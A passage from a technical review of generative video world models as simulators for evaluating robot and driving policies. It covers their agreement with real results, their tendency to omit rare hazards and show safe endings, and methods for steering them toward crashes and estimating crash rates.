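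Ma and colleagues used these findings to build GigaWorld-1, which scored 14.9% higher than the strongest general-purpose video model they tested. That figure is based on an average of six video measures, including aesthetic quality, so it doesn't mean 14.9% better agreement with real robots. A closed-loop test on four tasks is more relevant. In that test, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three competition entries. Two of those entries predicted success too often, while Veo predicted it too rarely, so no standard correction would turn a simulated success rate into a real one.

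| Simulator | Policies tested | Scoring | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | 8 checkpoints of one policy | People; success or failure | Accurate ranking, rates too low; for one policy under four scene changes, Pearson 0.86 and MMRV 0.06 |
| RoboWorld | 8 from RoboArena | VLM judge; progress from 0 to 5 | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| GWM-Robotics | 8 from RoboArena | People; progress | Pearson 0.95, MMRV 0.033 |
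| WorldGym | Several, including different sizes and checkpoints | VLM judge; success or failure | High correlation, ranking preserved |
| GigaWorld-1 | Robot policies on four tasks | VLM judge with human annotation | Closer to real rates than three competition entries |

### Policies unlike those already tested

All these figures describe particular sets of policies. Wu and colleagues object that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. In the formula above, m and f may be similar for the familiar policies but quite different for the new one. The eight checkpoints in the Veo study, for example, were variants of one policy, so editing the scenes tested the simulator on new surroundings but not on a policy that moves in an unfamiliar way.

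In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, an early version of WorldGym, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested their video model directly against LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. They trained the model partly on recordings of OpenVLA in LIBERO, then compared its predictions with LIBERO's results, first for OpenVLA and then for the same policy with random noise added to its actions. The noise made the robot move in ways that were rare in the training data.

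| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The video model underestimated the familiar policy and greatly overestimated the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it still preserved the order, which is true within each group. The four task groups stayed in order of difficulty, and more noise gave a lower score.

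Comparing the two groups is less reassuring. Normal OpenVLA's average success rate over the four kinds of task is 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the video model. With a little noise, its real success rate falls to 0.09, yet the video model's estimate is 0.50, slightly above its estimate for the working policy. That estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal could be chance, but the test still did not detect that the policy had stopped working. To produce these estimates, the video model and its VLM judge together must have turned at least 45% of the noisy policy's failures into successes and at least 36% of the normal policy's successes into failures. Later generators may do better, but this is the situation Wu and colleagues warn about, and a high correlation among familiar policies would not have revealed it.

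Training can steer a policy towards a simulator's mistakes, which random noise does not do. If engineers improve a policy by trial and error inside a video model, any movement that produces a false success earns the same reward as a real one, so the policy learns to repeat it. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller came to rely on vanishing fireballs in this way. Yu and colleagues point out that making a model more accurate on average doesn't solve the problem, because optimisation pushes the policy towards situations where the model is still too optimistic. Choosing the highest-scoring of several hundred checkpoints has a milder form of the same effect, since the simulator's errors are likely to have raised the winner's score.

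Yu and colleagues therefore treat ranking existing policies and training new ones as separate uses that need separate evidence. They propose that developers report an "exploitability gap", which measures how much optimisation exploits a model's errors. Recent work on generative world models rarely reports one. Measuring the gap requires a test outside the model. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains policies inside a learned model and then tests them in the conventional simulator that supplied the model's training data. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies inside WorldGym and then runs them on real robot arms.

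## Why sampled futures leave out rare hazards

Suppose a team runs a delivery robot through 1,000 generated street scenes, and a child never steps out from behind a parked van. The event may be so rare that 1,000 rollouts were too few to include it, a problem that more rollouts would fix. Or the video model may give it far less probability than it has on a real street, in which case the team could run the model for months and still not see it. The footage looks the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from it which problem they have.

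### How many rollouts a rare event needs

Let q be the probability that a single rollout contains the event. If the rollouts are independent, the probability that n of them all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If an event has a probability q = 1/10,000 of appearing in each rollout, 1,000 rollouts will miss it about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/q rollouts, or 30,000. At the speed Jeon and colleagues reported for RoboWorld, that would take about 720 hours of computing on H100 chips.

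If n rollouts contain no accident, the team can be 95% confident that q, the chance of an accident in each rollout, is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one. After 1,000 rollouts without an accident, the limit is 0.3%. For a robot that makes 1,000 deliveries a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly three accidents daily. The limit also assumes that the rollouts are independent, so a thousand continuations of only ten starting images are weak evidence about streets not shown in those images.

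The rate at which the model generates a hazard, q, can differ from the real rate, p. If p is 1/10,000 but the model has learned a q of 1/10,000,000, the team needs 30 million rollouts for the same 95% chance of seeing the hazard at least once. If q is zero, no number of rollouts will produce it. Even an exact measurement of q is useful only with separate evidence that q is close to p. Instead of waiting for a hazard to appear by chance, engineers can prescribe a dangerous movement for another vehicle, but the resulting video doesn't show how often such movements happen.

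A tester can tell the two causes apart by starting the model from moments when a real accident was almost certain. A model that has learned the right distribution will generate the accident in most of these rollouts, so a few dozen are enough to identify a model that hasn't.

### How safe endings get into the model

Zeng and Dong (2026) point out in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that safety-critical interactions remain sparse even in large driving logs. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, adds that the dangerous situations that do appear almost always end safely, because the drivers and safety operators who collect the data resolve most conflicts in time. The researchers call the resulting distortion survivorship bias.

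A safe ending may be the right prediction for the driver who made the recording, but it can be wrong when engineers use the model to test a different driver. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard. In the logs, the driver behind nearly always brakes too, and in the few cases where the driver kept going, the car ahead had probably moved off again. A network can fit these recordings perfectly by learning that a gap always remains between the cars. If a tester then requests a rollout in which the car behind keeps its speed, the network has no example of the crash that should follow. It can slow the car behind, contrary to the request, or move the car ahead out of the way. More logs of the same kind would also lack an example of the crash.

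### Guidance and distillation

Two common techniques can change the range of futures further after the main training. Guidance makes a generator follow its context more closely. At each stage of noise removal, the software computes one estimate with the full context and a reference estimate with less or none, then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = reference + g · (full-context estimate − reference)

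When g is 1, guidance has no effect. Its effect on the odds of an event is roughly

guided odds ≈ reference odds × (full-context odds / reference odds)^g

Suppose the odds of a crash are 1 to 100 in the reference and 1 to 1,000 once the model is conditioned on a calm-looking street. With g = 2.5, the guided odds fall to about 1 to 32,000. If the street looks dangerous and the context raises the odds to 1 to 10, the guided odds become about 3 to 1. Guidance can thus remove hazards that give little visible warning from the rollouts and make hazards with clear warning signs appear too often. In both cases, the share of rollouts that contain a crash no longer estimates its probability, even if the model had learned that probability correctly.

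Distillation trains a fast generator, the student, to reproduce the output of a slower one, the teacher. At best, the student inherits whatever the teacher leaves out. Some methods also penalise it heavily for generating what the teacher would not, but hardly at all for omissions. They minimise a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher generates a crash with probability ε and the student never does, but otherwise matches the teacher, the penalty is

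−ln(1 − ε) ≈ ε

If a distilled model (the student) omits a 1-in-10,000 crash but otherwise matches its teacher, the penalty under reverse KL divergence is about 0.0001, too small to have much influence on training. Under forward KL divergence, the penalty is infinite. Whether distillation drops rare hazards therefore depends on the method, and a developer who distils a model needs to repeat any hazard tests on the student.

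### Half a second before a crash

The Wisconsin researchers tested video models on 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a dataset of real traffic accidents. In each video, the car carrying the camera was involved in a collision. The researchers generated futures starting about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. They gave the models one frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. People then labelled each generated clip as a collision or not, without knowing which model had produced it.

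Two of the models, Vista and GEM, were existing driving world models. The researchers built the third, which they called a neutral world model because it was meant to favour neither safe nor dangerous endings. They trained it on 7,700 clips of routine driving from the nuScenes dataset, 1,745 calm clips from MM-AU and 6,194 crash clips. The usual training penalty treats every part of the image alike, and the background takes up most of the frame, so they increased the penalty for errors in areas showing other road users.

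| Model | Crashes generated 0.5 seconds before a real collision | False crashes in calm accident-dataset clips | False crashes in nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | At most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | At most 1% |
| Neutral model | 86% | 8% | At most 1% |

Each figure in the first column comes from one rollout per scene, but sampling error across 100 scenes can't explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points. Vista and GEM did even worse from the earlier starting points.

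The researchers sorted the missing crashes by how each model avoided them. Most often, the generated car departed from the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping short. In other common cases, the two vehicles moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze or broke down. Together, these accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished. When a van crossed in front of the camera car, Vista made the van disappear and GEM stopped the car. Before a rear-end collision, Vista kept the car in front at a steady distance, while GEM made it accelerate away.

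Most of these clips would look like ordinary driving to a viewer. Standard measures of video quality didn't reveal the problem either, because the neutral model scored about as well as the others, or better, on routine footage. However, the study counts frozen scenes together with same-speed motion, and freezing is a different kind of failure, so not every missing crash reflects a bias toward safe endings.

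### What else could explain the gap

A single frame shows where other vehicles are but not how fast they are moving. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 8 metres behind another. If the one in front is stationary, they will collide in about half a second. If both are moving at the same speed, they won't collide. A sharp photograph could look the same in either case. The second case is much more common in moving traffic, so some of the same-speed clips may be reasonable guesses from too little information, and even a perfect model would not score 100% on this test.

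However, the neutral model received the same frames and generated a crash in 86 of the 100 scenes. It may have used cues such as brake lights and the angle of the other vehicle. It may also have learned that danger in this kind of footage leads to a crash. The control clips can't rule that out, because they came from the start of each accident video, before anything abnormal had begun. They probably contain few near misses, in which the danger is just as visible but the vehicles don't collide. A model that generated a crash whenever another vehicle was close and in the way could do well on both the accident scenes and the control clips.

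The accident videos used in training have the same gap. Every emergency in them ends in a crash, and the remaining clips show the calm period beforehand, so the original bias is reversed within these videos. The nuScenes clips may offset this by including some conflicts that ended safely, but a fair test would need near misses matched to the crashes.

The car's path may also have signaled the crash to the models. Their input included the car's position at four points in the clip. The timings in the study's appendix imply about six frames per second, so in clips that start half a second before impact, all four points come after the collision. A car that stops suddenly or gets knocked sideways leaves a trace in those positions, although the researchers smoothed the path. The neutral model had trained on thousands of crash clips with such traces, and the calm clips had none.

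Vista and GEM also differed from the neutral model in architecture and guidance strength, and only the neutral model was trained on MM-AU. To isolate the effect of the crashes, researchers would need to retrain the neutral model on the same kind of dashcam footage without crashes.

A model trained this way may still generate crashes at the wrong rate. After the researchers repeated some clips to balance turning and straight driving, crashes made up 41% of the training samples, far more than in real driving. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real driving moments leads to a crash, and the model generates a crash for 86% of those moments and 1% of the others. More than 99% of its generated crashes would then be false alarms. They could still be useful as warnings, but their frequency would not measure risk.

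### Choosing between two actions

The same researchers tested whether the generated futures could help a car choose what to do. For each candidate path, a video model generates a future, and software scores it with

R = S · (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

T measures how long the car keeps at least a metre of clearance, P measures appropriate progress, and C measures comfort. All three lie between 0 and 1. S is a safety factor that equals 1 if no road user comes within half a metre, and otherwise t/8, where t is the time in seconds until the first such approach. An approach that close after one second cuts the score to an eighth of what it would have been.

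If the model omits the hazard, S stays at 1. The omission also affects the progress score, because the software rewards slowing down only if the model's own rollout of continued driving contains a conflict. In one scene with a pedestrian crossing, continuing scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 under the neutral model's futures. Under Vista's futures, continuing scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the software chose to continue.

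In a larger test, the researchers took 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM in which two driving policies disagreed and only one proposed a good path. Selecting paths with Vista gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the neutral model and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. Since the bad paths all scored below 0.2, these averages imply that Vista led to the better path in roughly 58–66% of scenes and the neutral model in roughly 77–82%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

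The researchers also recorded six trials in which they pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a research van. From each trial, they took five frames from before the crossing, when the safety operator drove on, and five from the operator's response, when the right choice was to brake. Before the crossing, Vista was right in all 30 frames and the neutral model in 27. Once the dummy was in the way, the neutral model chose to brake in all 30 frames and Vista in only nine.

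These tests are better evidence for the neutral model than its 86% score, because the candidate paths did not come from cars that had crashed and so could not reveal the answer. But the van tests were small, with 60 frames from six trials. The neutral model made three errors, all of them unnecessary braking on the last frame before the dummy moved. There were only six such frames, so it was wrong in half of the cases closest to a near miss. The researchers call these errors safety-conservative, which is fair for one crossing, but a car that braked unnecessarily at every kerb would be hard to use.

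The neutral model also takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame clip, which is far too slow to use in a moving car. The researchers suggest distilling the model to speed it up, but that would require repeating the collision test.

A planner that searches over many actions can exploit a video model's omission of hazards, much as a policy trained inside the model does. *SAFER* (2026) points out that in driving, the experience needed to correct such errors consists of failures. It therefore has the world model learn from failures that others make, which an expert judges.

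### Robot models that predict success

Collections of robot demonstrations have a similar bias, because researchers usually keep the successful attempts. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested whether video models show a robot succeeding even when its actions should fail. They started with actions that complete a task and altered them in one of six ways, such as loosening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it. They then scored how often the video preserved the failure. The results for 12 model configurations varied widely, as these examples show:

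| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| The same, after further training on GR-1 robot data | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| The same, after further training on GR-1 robot data | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Happy Horse | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0% | 87.2% |

The further training, which consisted mostly of successful demonstrations, made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at showing ordinary tasks and much worse at showing failures. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither this kind of training nor a larger model reliably fixes the bias.

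Part of that fall may simply be because the smaller model rarely showed a task completed at all before the extra training, so it had fewer opportunities to show a false success. The larger model's result is harder to interpret, because it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks but also preserved only 12.8% of failures. The test compares the altered rollout with the ordinary one, so a low score may mean that the video hardly changed when the actions did. Wan 2.1 and Happy Horse were tested differently because they take text, so they received a written description of the faulty action.

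MiraBench also assumes that the altered actions would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *World Models Dream of Success* by running similarly altered actions in the LIBERO simulator. In one group of tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. A video that shows success after a small disturbance may therefore be correct, and a fair test has to use actions that are known to fail.

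Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy on the 484 sequences that failed. The model predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go, and they counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The released model predicted success for 79% of the failing sequences. It also gave successful and failing actions almost the same average value, so its predictions were no better than chance at telling them apart.

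To repair the model, the researchers altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered actions, and trained the model on both the failures and the remaining successes. This reduced false predictions of success to 30%, or 38% on average over four training runs. The probability that the model would give a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure rose from 0.50 to 0.74. However, the repaired model also predicted failure for 38% of the successful sequences, compared with 31% for a model given the same amount of further training on the official data alone.

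On another group of tasks, LIBERO-10, the released model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of successful ones. A simulator can avoid optimism by always predicting failure, so an optimism score means little without the false-alarm rate.

The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared training on altered demonstrations that failed with training on an equal number of new failures by the robot's own policy. The altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values for success and failure, compared with 0.014 for the policy's own failures. An altered demonstration starts from the same situation as a successful one and differs only in its later actions, so the model can't predict both outcomes from the scene alone. Failures from unrelated situations may only teach it which scenes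 look unpromising. By the same reasoning, driving models would probably benefit from pairs of crashes and near misses that begin alike.

The evidence from generated images is weaker. Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World, a video model, and checked whether its predicted images were closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. In two tests on a physical robot arm, a model trained further on successful demonstrations alone predicted images closer to success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. One model repaired with the altered demonstrations did so for 10 of 30. In simulation, these errors fell from eight to six on ten new pairs, which could easily be chance.

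### Fires, splashes and other accidents

*ICAT* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether video generators show the consequences of dangerous actions, such as putting frozen food into hot oil or water on burning magnesium. Its 909 cases, set in homes, laboratories and factories, are based on 350 documented hazards, of which 42 came from incident reports and 308 from safety standards and guidance. Each generator received a starting image and an instruction that left out the expected outcome. People scored eight videos per case on whether the dangerous conditions were present, the robot carried out the action, and the documented consequence followed.

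Google's Veo 3.1 did best, but even its best of eight videos showed the whole sequence in only 13.3% of cases. In 515 cases, its best video had the right conditions and the right action, but only 121 of those (23.5%) also showed the expected consequence at about the right severity. OpenAI's Sora 2 did so in 17.3% of the cases where it got the conditions and action right, and the other four generators never did. In most of the videos that omitted the consequence, the scene continued as if nothing had gone wrong. A re-audit found a different plausible hazard in only 8.5% of them.

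The eight attempts also help to distinguish bad luck from a learned omission. Of all Veo's videos with the right conditions and action, 14.7% showed the consequence. If each video had the same independent chance, two suitable attempts per case would produce at least one success in 27% of cases, and eight would do so in 72%. Veo actually had at least one success in 23.5% of cases. Its successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain cases, and in many others, more attempts would probably have helped little.

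The same systems could depict many of the hazards when Lai and colleagues described the outcome in the prompt, so lack of visual knowledge is not the main obstacle. Commercial safeguards may play a part, since Sora 2 refused 42% of requests and Veo rewrites every prompt before generating a video. Some clips may also have ended too soon after the action. Even a perfect simulator would score below 100%, because documented consequences don't always occur. For example, frozen food in hot oil doesn't cause a fire every time. These explanations don't make the videos safer to rely on, because an engineer who watched Veo's clips of a robot at a deep fryer would usually see nothing go wrong.

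### Models that do show failures

A video model adapted using only successful demonstrations can still generate failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet, a robot video model trained on a large mixture of robot data and then adapted to the BRIDGE dataset using only successes. The failures it generated in BRIDGE scenes included a gripper that stopped short of its target and another that drifted away after contact.

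These examples were selected and don't include a failure rate, so they don't show how often Prophet turned other failures into successes. However, indirect evidence suggests that its failures were informative. Zhang and colleagues used Prophet to train policies by trial and error, with a method that compares rollouts in a group. The policy learns nothing from a group if every rollout receives the same score. After training on four tasks, one policy's success rate on a real robot rose from 52% to 82%. It could hardly have improved so much if every attempt in Prophet had appeared to succeed.

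Prophet's failures were also the kind a model can work out from movement alone. If a gripper stops five centimetres from a cup, a model that follows the commands accurately won't move the cup, even if it has never seen a failed grasp. But whether a smooth bottle slips or hot oil catches fire depends on properties that the commands don't specify, so the model has to rely more on what happened in its training videos.

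In the recordings from Zhang and colleagues' own robot, the operator occasionally adjusted an object's position partway through a task, and some of Prophet's generated rollouts contained similar adjustments. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of fidelity to the data, but it is a problem for testers. A policy may succeed in the video only because the object moved, and nobody will be there to move it when the robot works alone.

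## Directing driving-scene models toward dangerous events

An engineer can request a specific scene, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, instead of waiting for a generator to produce it. *GAIA-2* (2025), a technical report from the British company Wayve, lists most of the controls that driving models offer for this. The engineer can set the speed and steering of the ego vehicle (the car that carries the cameras), the positions and sizes of other road users, the road layout, the weather and the time of day.

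Some controls leave more to the generator than others. An engineer who draws a box for a child in every frame fixes the child's path, and the generator only fills in the child's appearance. With a text prompt such as "a child runs into the road", the generator also determines when the child appears, where the child comes from and how fast the child runs. The child may then appear too far ahead for the scene to be a useful test.

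Engineers can also replay a logged drive with one thing changed, such as the car's speed, which makes it easier to trace a different outcome to that change. But the log records only how everyone else behaved in the original drive. If the car no longer yields to a cyclist, the simulator can either repeat the cyclist's recorded path, as if the car had yielded, or use the generator to predict a reaction.

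### Waymo World Model and GAIA-3

The robotaxi company Waymo made its Waymo World Model by adapting Genie 3 to driving. The model takes driving actions, scene layouts and text as input and generates both camera images and lidar data. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a 3D point cloud. Genie 3 was trained on 2D video, so Waymo trained it further to produce point clouds in the format of Waymo's sensors. The model can also convert a dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

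Waymo started from Genie 3 because a simulator trained only on a fleet's own recordings learns from limited experience. Its published clips include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Waymo says the model lets it explore situations that its fleet never observed. It has no lidar recordings of those situations to compare with the generated points, so the image and the point cloud could match each other while both showing an elephant of the wrong size.

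Engineers also take a drive in which the car yielded and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Waymo points out that Gaussian splatting breaks down visually when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, and says its own model stays realistic. But the outcome depends mainly on what the other driver would have done. A model with the safe-ending bias that the Wisconsin researchers found in Vista and GEM would tend to make the other driver stop in time, so going ahead would look safe.

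These are Waymo's descriptions of selected clips, and the company gives no measurements of how often the model's version of a drive matches a real one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" simulators and "student" versions that use less compute and run simulations at scale, so the students are the ones that need hazard tests.

Wayve's newer model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on roughly ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. Wayve designed it mainly for evaluation. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that engineers can use it to create dangerous "what-if" scenes, show the same scene through another vehicle's cameras, or vary a scene's appearance while testing the same behaviour.

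Wayve also says that early studies found a close match between tests in GAIA-3 and real driving, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. To support the first claim, Wayve would need to compare simulated and real results policy by policy, as Choromanski and colleagues did for robots. The rejection rate shows how many generated tests were usable, but not whether those tests were accurate. Wayve and the University of Warwick are still studying whether such models can be used for formal safety evaluation in their DriveSafeSim project. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

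### Hybrids that keep the world state outside the video model

In a hybrid simulator, conventional software tracks where everything is and the video model only draws the scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that does this job inside AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The driving policy sends AlpaSim its planned path.
2. AlpaSim moves the car and updates the rest of the scene, calling on separate programs for jobs such as physics.
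3. Software draws a plain diagram of the new scene from each camera's viewpoint, with lines for lanes and shaded boxes for road users.
4. OmniDreams turns the diagram, a text description and its recent frames into realistic video, which goes back to the policy.

A tester can therefore look up the child's position, which few video world models allow. According to *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AlpaSim can also check for collisions using explicit geometry. If the car's path crosses the child's box, AlpaSim records a collision, even if the video model would have tended to generate a safe ending.

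The video can still differ from the stored scene, and the policy acts on the video. If OmniDreams draws the child too faintly, the policy may be blamed for hitting someone it could not detect. The simulator could also miss a collision. NVIDIA gives a mattress on top of a car as an example of unusual objects that generative models can depict. If the video showed the mattress falling into the road but AlpaSim had no box for it, the car could drive through it without AlpaSim recording a collision.

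Another limitation is that OmniDreams delays the policy's reactions. It generates 8 frames at a time with one camera and 16 with four, and the car's path must be settled before each batch begins, so the policy can't respond to anything new until the batch ends. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames last 0.53 seconds, during which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 8 metres. If the child steps out just after a batch begins, this delay may cause a collision that a real car would have avoided.

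The boxes for other road users follow paths prepared in advance, for example from a real recording. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, a recorded driver behind it won't react and may cause an unrealistic collision.

NVIDIA reports that the single-camera version produces 68 frames per second on one GB300 chip, and the four-camera version produces 105 per camera on 16 chips. To reach these speeds, the developers distilled the model by minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it may have lost rare events. The boxes in the diagram should limit this loss because they specify where each road user belongs. They help less with details they leave out, such as whether a pedestrian is about to stumble.

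Someone still has to decide how the boxes should move to create a dangerous event. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) starts with the crash and works backward. The method, COSTER, estimates the likely speeds of vehicles around a target car and picks the moment when those speeds vary most. It places a new vehicle in contact with the target, choosing a position and speed that suit the surrounding traffic. A trained network then reconstructs a path that could have brought the vehicle there. Driving agents trained on these scenes had 31% fewer collisions in dangerous scenarios from a Waymo dataset. COSTER doesn't produce video, but its paths can supply the box movements that a hybrid needs.

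### Searching for the noise that produces a crash

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) needs no boxes because the user describes an outcome in words, such as "a collision occurs", and the method searches for a version of the clip in which it happens. The clip is generated by a diffusion model with a sampling method that adds no further randomness, so the starting image, the car's actions and the initial noise together determine the whole clip. StressDream keeps the image and actions fixed and changes only the noise.

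For the driving model Vista, the starting noise ε consists of 921,600 numbers. StressDream generates a clip from random noise and asks a vision-language model whether the event occurs in it. It then computes a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

event score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Next, it works out which small change to the pixels would raise the score and uses that as an approximate guide for changing the noise. An exact calculation would have to go back through all 50 stages of noise removal, which takes a lot of memory. In the driving experiments, the method repeats the whole process 20 times.

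With no other constraint, the search may raise the score by moving to noise unlike any the model received in training, and the video may become distorted. StressDream therefore adds terms that keep the noise typical. One uses the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. For random noise with D components, this is almost always very close to √D, which for Vista is 960. The penalty is

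(‖ε‖ − 960)²

Two more terms discourage correlations between the components and patterns that repeat across the image.

Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a toy car whose steering randomly reversed 20% of the time. They knew the rules, so they could work out which of 5,000 test drives might enter a forbidden area. StressDream found more of the possible failures than ten random samples per drive did. It rarely generated impossible failures, but it generated many when the plausibility terms were removed. A measure of the generated images' distance from the training data averaged 167 for ordinary samples, 172 for StressDream and 697 for StressDream without those terms.

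The driving tests of StressDream used a version of Vista trained further on footage that included collisions. The tests covered 100 scenes from a driving dataset, with events such as a pedestrian crossing or a vehicle merging, and 200 moments just before collisions recorded by dashcams. An automated evaluator not used in the search judged how well each clip matched the requested event. StressDream scored higher than the best of several random samples generated with the same budget. In a smaller test on five examples of rare events, StressDream scored higher after 20 steps than the best of 40 random samples.

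Five examples is a small sample, and the score measures agreement with a description, so it doesn't show how many clips contained a physically believable crash. Seo and colleagues also report that StressDream raised the detection of failures from 54% to 94%, but that result is for robot arms. Detection here means the share of real failed attempts for which the generated video also showed a failure. The search also produced failures for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these had been risky and had succeeded by luck, which is reasonable for a robot carrying an open bag of coffee beans but makes false alarms hard to count. The method is also slow, because each step needs a new clip, which can take several minutes to generate.

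### Producing an event and estimating its frequency

The chance of a crash of this kind on a given trip is the product of two quantities:

P(crash) = P(child steps out) × P(crash | child steps out)

Steered footage can help measure how the policy responds once the child is there, but only data from real streets can show how often a child appears. Figures from the launch of GAIA-2, reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, put the US crash rate at about one every 535,000 miles, with 0.064% of crashes involving a tree. That is about one tree crash per 836 million miles. An engineer can generate a thousand tree crashes in an afternoon, but they won't show how often such crashes happen on real roads.

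Statisticians have a way to correct for deliberately making an event too common. Let p(x) be the real probability of scene x, q(x) its probability in the simulator, and f(x) the quantity of interest, which here is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The real crash rate is the average of f over scenes drawn from p. Multiplying and dividing by q turns it into an average over simulated scenes:

E_p[f] = ∑ f(x) p(x) = ∑ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) = E_q[f · p/q]

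The ratio p/q is the importance weight. The identity holds if q is above zero for every scene that could really end in a crash. Suppose a child steps out on 1 trip in 10,000, and the engineers make it happen in half of 1,000 simulated trips. The policy hits the child in 50 of them:

| Scene | Real probability p | Simulated probability q | Weight p/q | Simulated trips | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
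| Child steps out | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 500 | 50 |
| No child | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 500 | 0 |

Without weights, 50 crashes in 1,000 trips give a crash rate of 5%. Giving each crash a weight of 0.0002 changes the estimate to 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would need about 5 million trips for an equally precise estimate.

This method takes much less simulation, but the engineers had to supply their own figure for how often children step out, 1 trip in 10,000. If the real rate is 1 trip in 1,000, the crash rate estimated from the same clips rises tenfold, to 1 trip in 10,000. The estimate also assumes that simulated children step out the way real ones do. StressDream searches for bad outcomes, so the share of its clips that end in a crash would overstate the danger even on trips where a child does step out.

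The weights usually can't be calculated for a steered video generator. If an engineer types a prompt or picks a scene by hand, there may be no defined probability q. StressDream starts from random noise with a known probability density, but the density after 20 search steps is unknown. Calculating it would require tracking how the search stretches and compresses a 921,600-dimensional space. The search might also never reach some of the noise that leads to a crash, and then the identity would not hold.

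The plausibility terms check whether the noise resembles a random draw, so they don't provide the missing probability. Noise that leads to a crash can pass this check whether crashes occur in one in ten of the model's clips or one in ten million. Even perfect weights for the noise would only give the frequency of crashes in the model's clips, not on real streets.

The prospects are better when a few numbers describe the dangerous event, such as the gap and speed at which another car cuts in. Engineers can estimate how often each combination occurs from traffic records and choose q themselves. Kim and Choi note that early work on rare events applied importance sampling to parameters of this kind. It can also work in a hybrid. Let z be the movement of the boxes and g(x | z) the probability that the simulator then produces video x. If the policy and the video model stay the same, the weight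 is

p(z) g(x | z) / [q(z) g(x | z)] = p(z) / q(z)

The term for the video cancels, so the calculation doesn't require the probability of a million pixels. Mistakes in the video still affect the result, because the policy responds to them.

A steered clip is useful even without an estimate of how often the event happens on real roads, if it exposes a fault that testers can confirm. If the policy fails to brake for the child, testers can repeat the scene with a dummy on a test track, much as Google DeepMind's testers rebuilt the scene with the laptop and scissors.

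### Training on rare events

Liu and colleagues used generated video to train a driving policy, Alpamayo R1, which needs four camera views. Many rare events were recorded only by a single forward-facing dashcam. OpenLongTail estimates the car's path from this real footage and generates what side and rear cameras might have recorded.

The trained policies were tested in AlpaSim on rare events such as roadworks and unusual vehicles. AlpaSim used 3D reconstructions of real drives for these tests, so the footage did not come from the generator used in training the policies.

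| Extra training for Alpamayo R1 | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
| The same, plus rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated views, from NVIDIA and Waymo footage | 0.748 | 5.6% |

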